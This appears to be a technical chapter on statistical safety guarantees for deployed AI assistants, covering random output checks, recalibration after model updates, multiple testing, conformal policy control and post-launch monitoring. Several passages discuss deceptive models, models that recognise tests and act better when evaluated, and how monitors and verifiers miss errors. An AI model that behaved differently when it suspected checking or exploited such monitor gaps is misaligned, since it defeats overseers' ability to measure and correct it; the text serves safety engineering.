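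One proposal is to check a random share of the model's live outputs. Supporters argue that safety then comes from the checks rather than from any assumption that test data resemble live data. A deceptive model has much less freedom when any output might be checked than when people trust its outputs without looking. Critics reply that this is ordinary validation, because choosing live outputs at random makes the checked and unchecked ones exchangeable, so the usual theorems apply. They accept that the bound doesn't require the training data to resemble live data, but expect a model trained on different data to fail more of the checks.

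The critics seem right about the statistics. The supporters' argument about deception adds something only if the model can't predict which outputs people will check.

The two sides disagree more sharply about outputs that people can't check directly. Supporters would let the model justify its answer, for example in a debate with another model, and accept the answer if the justification convinced the checker that a full investigation would reach the same conclusion. Critics object that this assumes people are convinced only by true claims. If there are persuasive arguments for false answers, the checker's verdict is another proxy label.

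Random checks still give only an average-case guarantee. Their supporters accept this but argue that the guarantee is still valuable, which is reasonable when individual errors are small and the company can correct them. It's much less reassuring when a single error could be catastrophic. If exactly one of a million outputs is catastrophic and the company checks a random 1 percent of them, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody checks the catastrophic one. Even if someone does, the check may come too late.

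Worst-case guarantees are possible for some rules that software can check exactly. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on an assistant's transfers to any one recipient. A gate can add up the day's transfers and block any payment that would exceed the cap. It needs no calibration data, and it enforces the cap for any sequence of proposed payments, including one chosen by an attacker, as long as its records and clock are correct. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients can't be checked exactly, because a fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal information.

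Such a gate also can't enforce some exact rules. For example, it can't ensure that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it has to allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come.

A company can combine a statistical guarantee with an exact rule. Suppose each task involves one payment, and an exact rule caps that payment at $100. If at most 5 percent of tasks end in a wrong payment on average, the expected loss from wrong payments is at most $5 per task. Without the cap, the same 5 percent guarantee would not limit the expected loss.

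## Systems that are assumed to stay the same after calibration

The company's 500 labels describe the answers of one system, which includes the model, its written instructions, the tools it can call and the decoding policy (the rule for picking each word from the model's probabilities). Changing any of these can change the answers, their confidence scores or both, and the labels then no longer describe the system in use.

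Even changing the prompts can require recalibration. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that targeted recalibration could restore their method's guarantees after the prompts changed.

### Model updates

A company that rents its model from a provider may not control when the model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's release falls outside the company's own change-control process, so people there may not think to recheck the system. The paper proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new version of the model, until the agent passes validation again.

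In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what can happen without such a check. They studied probes that read a model's activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 public updates and repeated the test for two of them on a second dataset, making 18 comparisons.

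The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. It at least doubled in two of the other nine and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the input format, so the results don't show which updates are safest. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

The probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before, and the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. An update that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but it pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1 percent of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the share of harmless prompts flagged to about 15 percent.

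A company can detect this by running its stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimating the false-alarm rate from the average and spread of their scores. Across layers of the models in the first group, this check caught 92 percent of the damaging changes and correctly cleared 90 percent of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught only 2 percent of the damaging changes. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4 percent of its target.

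This repair needs no new labels because a harmless prompt stays harmless whichever model receives it. The repair would not work for the assistant in the running example, because a new model produces new answers to the same 500 prompts, and someone has to label those answers before the company can recalibrate.

Before paying for labels, the company can run the old and new versions on its stored prompts and count how often the outcome changes, for example from answering to withholding. *RADE* (2026) proposes this as a measure of behavioural drift. If the outcome changes on 30 of 500 prompts, the drift is 6 percent, and staff can inspect those 30 first. The measure does not detect a change from a right answer to a wrong one if both versions release their answers.

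### Twenty versions and one calibration set

Suppose the company tests 20 versions of its assistant one after another on the same 500 prompts, each at δ = 0.1, and ships the first version that passes. Every version releases 200 answers and has a true selective risk just above the 10 percent target, so none should pass.

With the binomial bound, a version passes if at most 14 of its 200 released answers are wrong, which has a probability of about 9 percent. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 1 − 0.907²⁰, or 86 percent. But the results will probably be correlated, because all the versions are tested on the same prompts. If the versions were nearly identical, they would pass or fail together, and the chance would stay near 9 percent. The company can't easily tell how strongly the results are correlated.

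The 10 percent limit therefore applies only to the chance that one bad version, chosen before anyone saw the results, passes its test. If the company tries 20 versions, its chance of shipping a bad one can be higher than 10 percent.

The Bonferroni correction restores that limit by testing each version at δ/20 = 0.005. A version then passes only if at most 9 of its 200 released answers are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.35 percent. The chance that any of the 20 passes is at most 20 × 0.35 = 7 percent, however correlated the results are. The drawback is that a version needs an observed error rate of at most 4.5 percent to pass, instead of 7 percent. The company can't use fixed-sequence testing to avoid this stricter threshold, because that method stops at the first failure and the company keeps testing until a version passes.

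Dividing by 20 is enough only if the developers learn nothing from each test except that the version failed. If they read the wrong answers and tune the next version to fix them, the calibration set has become training data, and dividing by the number of versions is no longer a valid correction.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied developers who keep updating a model after some versions pass, and who see only whether each version passed. Each result can lead to one of two next versions, so 2²⁰ − 1 (about a million) different versions could come up over 20 tests. Dividing δ by this number would allow a version at most one error among its 200 released answers.

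Feng and colleagues lessen this problem by passing an approved version's share of δ on to later tests and by accounting for how similar the versions are. In a simulation with 15 tests, their best method approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two under the ordinary correction. In another simulation, the starting model was already the best possible, and a developer tried 50 changes on one test set of 100 cases. Testing each change at the 10 percent level without a correction led to the approval of at least one inferior update 75 percent of the time.

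A trial may not reveal the problems caused by reusing calibration cases. In one simulation in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026), using the same cases at three successive stages caused no detectable failure, although no theorem covered the procedure.

Fresh calibration data don't help if the company repeats the calibration and keeps the result it likes best. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) calculates the effect for conformal prediction sets, and the same reasoning applies to the joint error. In the running example, the true joint error varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If the company draws 20 calibration sets and uses the lowest of the 20 thresholds, the true joint error will average about 12.5 percent, even though each threshold alone satisfies the 10 percent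 guarantee.

The simplest solution is to choose a version and then test it once on 500 prompts that weren't used to choose it. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) proves a coverage guarantee for choosing among several conformal methods, provided the choice doesn't depend on the calibration data.

### Inputs that respond to the system

The calibration prompts came from people who had never used the assistant. After launch, users who get no answer may rephrase and try again. Suppose the model gets 20 percent of questions wrong however people phrase them, and a wrong answer clears the threshold a quarter of the time. If everyone asks once, the joint error is 5 percent. If users rephrase up to four times and each attempt gets an independent score, the system eventually releases a wrong answer to 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent, of the questions it gets wrong, which is about 15 percent of all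 questions. As in safety hacking, repeated attempts make it more likely that the filter lets an error through.

An agent's own actions can change its later inputs. If it edits a file, it later reads the edited version. If it searches for a better design, each result influences which design it tries next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) covers cases where an agent chooses inputs based on past data but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

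They proved that conformal prediction can be valid for any joint distribution with a probability density. Under exchangeability, each of the 501 cases is equally likely to be the live one. The general method instead gives case i the weight

wᵢ = (sum of f over all orderings that put case i last) / (sum of f over all orderings),

where f is the joint density of the data in a given order. This weight is the probability that case i is the live one, given the 501 cases without their order. With only two cases, A and B, suppose the density is 0.3 for A followed by B and 0.1 for B followed by A. Then B is the live case with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent. The method uses these weights when it counts ranks to set the threshold.

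To apply the theorem directly, the company would have to know f, which includes how labels depend on inputs. Conformal methods are useful largely because companies don't know this. The company would also have to add up f over every ordering of the 501 cases, and the number of orderings has more than 1,100 digits.

Both problems are easier when the agent's own choices cause the shift. The relation between inputs and labels contributes the same factor to every ordering, so it cancels out of the fraction. The fraction then depends only on the probability that the agent would choose each input, which the agent's developers can often compute. They can also shorten the sum by considering only the most recent choices.

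Prinster and colleagues tested this approximation on simulated protein design and on active learning, in which a model chooses which examples get labelled. The method kept coverage at its target when standard conformal prediction fell below it. However, some of its prediction intervals were infinitely wide and therefore gave no information.

### Conformal Policy Control

The 2024 method measures the uncertainty of an agent whose behaviour is fixed. If the company uses such measurements to choose between behaviours, it will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated, as with the 20 versions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the choice part of the calibration.

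A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action in a given situation. The method starts with a trusted policy π₀, such as a version already in use, whose true risk is at most α. The company records what this policy does and labels each violation. It then trains a new policy π by any method it likes and deploys a compromise between the two:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)),

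where x is the situation, a is the action and β limits the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an action can be than under the trusted policy. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the trusted policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose an agent handles refund requests by paying them or referring them to a person. The trusted policy pays 10 percent of requests, and the new policy would pay 70 percent. With β = 2, the formula gives paying a value of 0.2 and referring a value of 0.3. After rescaling, the agent pays 40 percent of requests.

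The company estimates the risk of this compromise by reweighting its old data. Suppose the trusted policy paid 50 of 500 requests and referred 450, and that 10 payments and 5 referrals were violations. With β = 2, payments are four times as common as under the trusted policy, and referrals are two-thirds as common. The estimated risk is

(10 × 4 + 5 × 0.667 + 4) / (500 + 4) = 9.4 percent.

The final 4 in the numerator is what the unseen case would contribute if it had the maximum loss and the largest possible weight. This estimate is within the 10 percent target, but the same calculation gives 15.5 percent for the unrestricted new policy.

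The algorithm starts with a small β, raises it until the estimate exceeds the target, and keeps the last value for which the estimate did not exceed it. In this example, β is about 2.26, and the agent pays 43 percent of requests. To act, the agent draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π). If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 2, it would accept every referral but only 29 percent of payments.

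Prinster and colleagues prove that

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is a bound on the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. If α is 10 percent, B is 1 and ε is 2 percent, the bound is 11.8 percent. The method therefore guarantees the user's exact target only if β doesn't move at all. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These are impractical to compute after several rounds of updates, so the experiments treated all the past policies as a single mixture.

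In one experiment, the method controlled active learning on three datasets with a 20 percent limit on violations. It met the limit while the model's prediction error fell, and in some cases the model ended up more accurate than without the limit. In another experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates molecule design. Without control, over 80 percent of its proposals eventually broke the constraints. With limits above 60 percent, the search improved slightly because it wasted fewer attempts. That is useful for design, but a limit that high would be far too loose for an agent whose violations cause harm.

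In another experiment, Prinster and colleagues removed false claims from medical answers using a threshold rather than a policy. They chose the threshold using the running maximum of the average loss, a method that previously had only an asymptotic guarantee. They give it a finite-sample bound that holds when the loss changes gradually with the threshold and replacing one case hardly moves the threshold. A yes-or-no loss on each released answer doesn't meet the first condition.

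Policy control still relies on several assumptions. The trusted policy must be safe enough, and it must assign some probability to every action the new policy might take. The company must be able to calculate the probabilities of actions under both policies, which a model provider may not reveal. Finally, situations must keep arriving from the same distribution. The method accounts for an agent that pays refunds more often, but not for customers who notice this and submit more false claims.

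### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) reports that, during one experimental training run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The paper also presents evidence that this awareness made models less likely to take covert actions.

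Suppose a model releases an unacceptable answer to 12 percent of prompts when it doesn't suspect a test, and to none when it does. If it suspects a test in 20.6 percent of calibration cases and in no live ones, the company should expect to measure an error rate of 9.5 percent, which is under the target. The effect could be larger or smaller in a real system, because the 20.6 percent comes from a single run and counts only suspicion that the model put in writing, and because a model that suspects a test may change its behaviour only slightly.

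More realistic tests would be harder for a model to distinguish from deployment. But *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can bound behavior that changes only after the assessment ends.

### Monitoring with the power to withdraw approval

If the company keeps checking answers after launch and can withdraw its approval, later misconduct can still affect the decision. The company can use a betting test like the one for exchangeability, but with bets on the error rate. It starts again with one unit of money and checks a random sample of released answers, doubling the money after each wrong answer and multiplying it by 8/9 after each right one. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 20 percent error rate divided by its probability at a 10 percent rate.

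The company withdraws approval if the money reaches 20 units. A false alarm here is a withdrawal while the true error rate is at most 10 percent, and the chance of one is again at most 5 percent. If every answer were wrong from the start, the company would withdraw approval after five checks. If it checked one answer in ten, about 50 wrong answers would have gone out by then.

This simple test has two weaknesses. A long run of right answers shrinks the money, so after 100 in a row, reaching 20 units would take 22 consecutive errors. The test also detects small increases in the error rate poorly. At 14 percent, the money tends to shrink, so the system could exceed its target indefinitely without losing approval.

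Singh addresses the second weakness by spreading the bets over many possible error rates. With permanent withdrawal, the number of errors above an agreed rate grows roughly no faster than the square root of the number of tasks, whatever the sequence of outcomes. A hundred times as many tasks would allow about ten times as many excess errors, so the excess allowed per task shrinks over time. Because the bound applies to the running total, a system that makes few errors early on can make more later without exceeding it. Withdrawal also reduces the number of tasks the system completes, and a false alarm would permanently remove a system that was working properly.

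All of this depends on how well the monitor recognises errors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) finds that a single calibrated threshold on a verifier's score works well for real-time monitoring, but cautions that the monitor inherits the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier in the betting test missed half of all errors, a true error rate of 20 percent would be measured as 10 percent, and the company would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever withdrawing approval.

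The company also needs a fallback for when it withdraws approval, such as an earlier version of the assistant or a team of people. An earlier version's guarantee may also have expired if users have changed since it was calibrated. To keep the fallback ready, the company would have to keep labelling a sample of live prompts for it as well.
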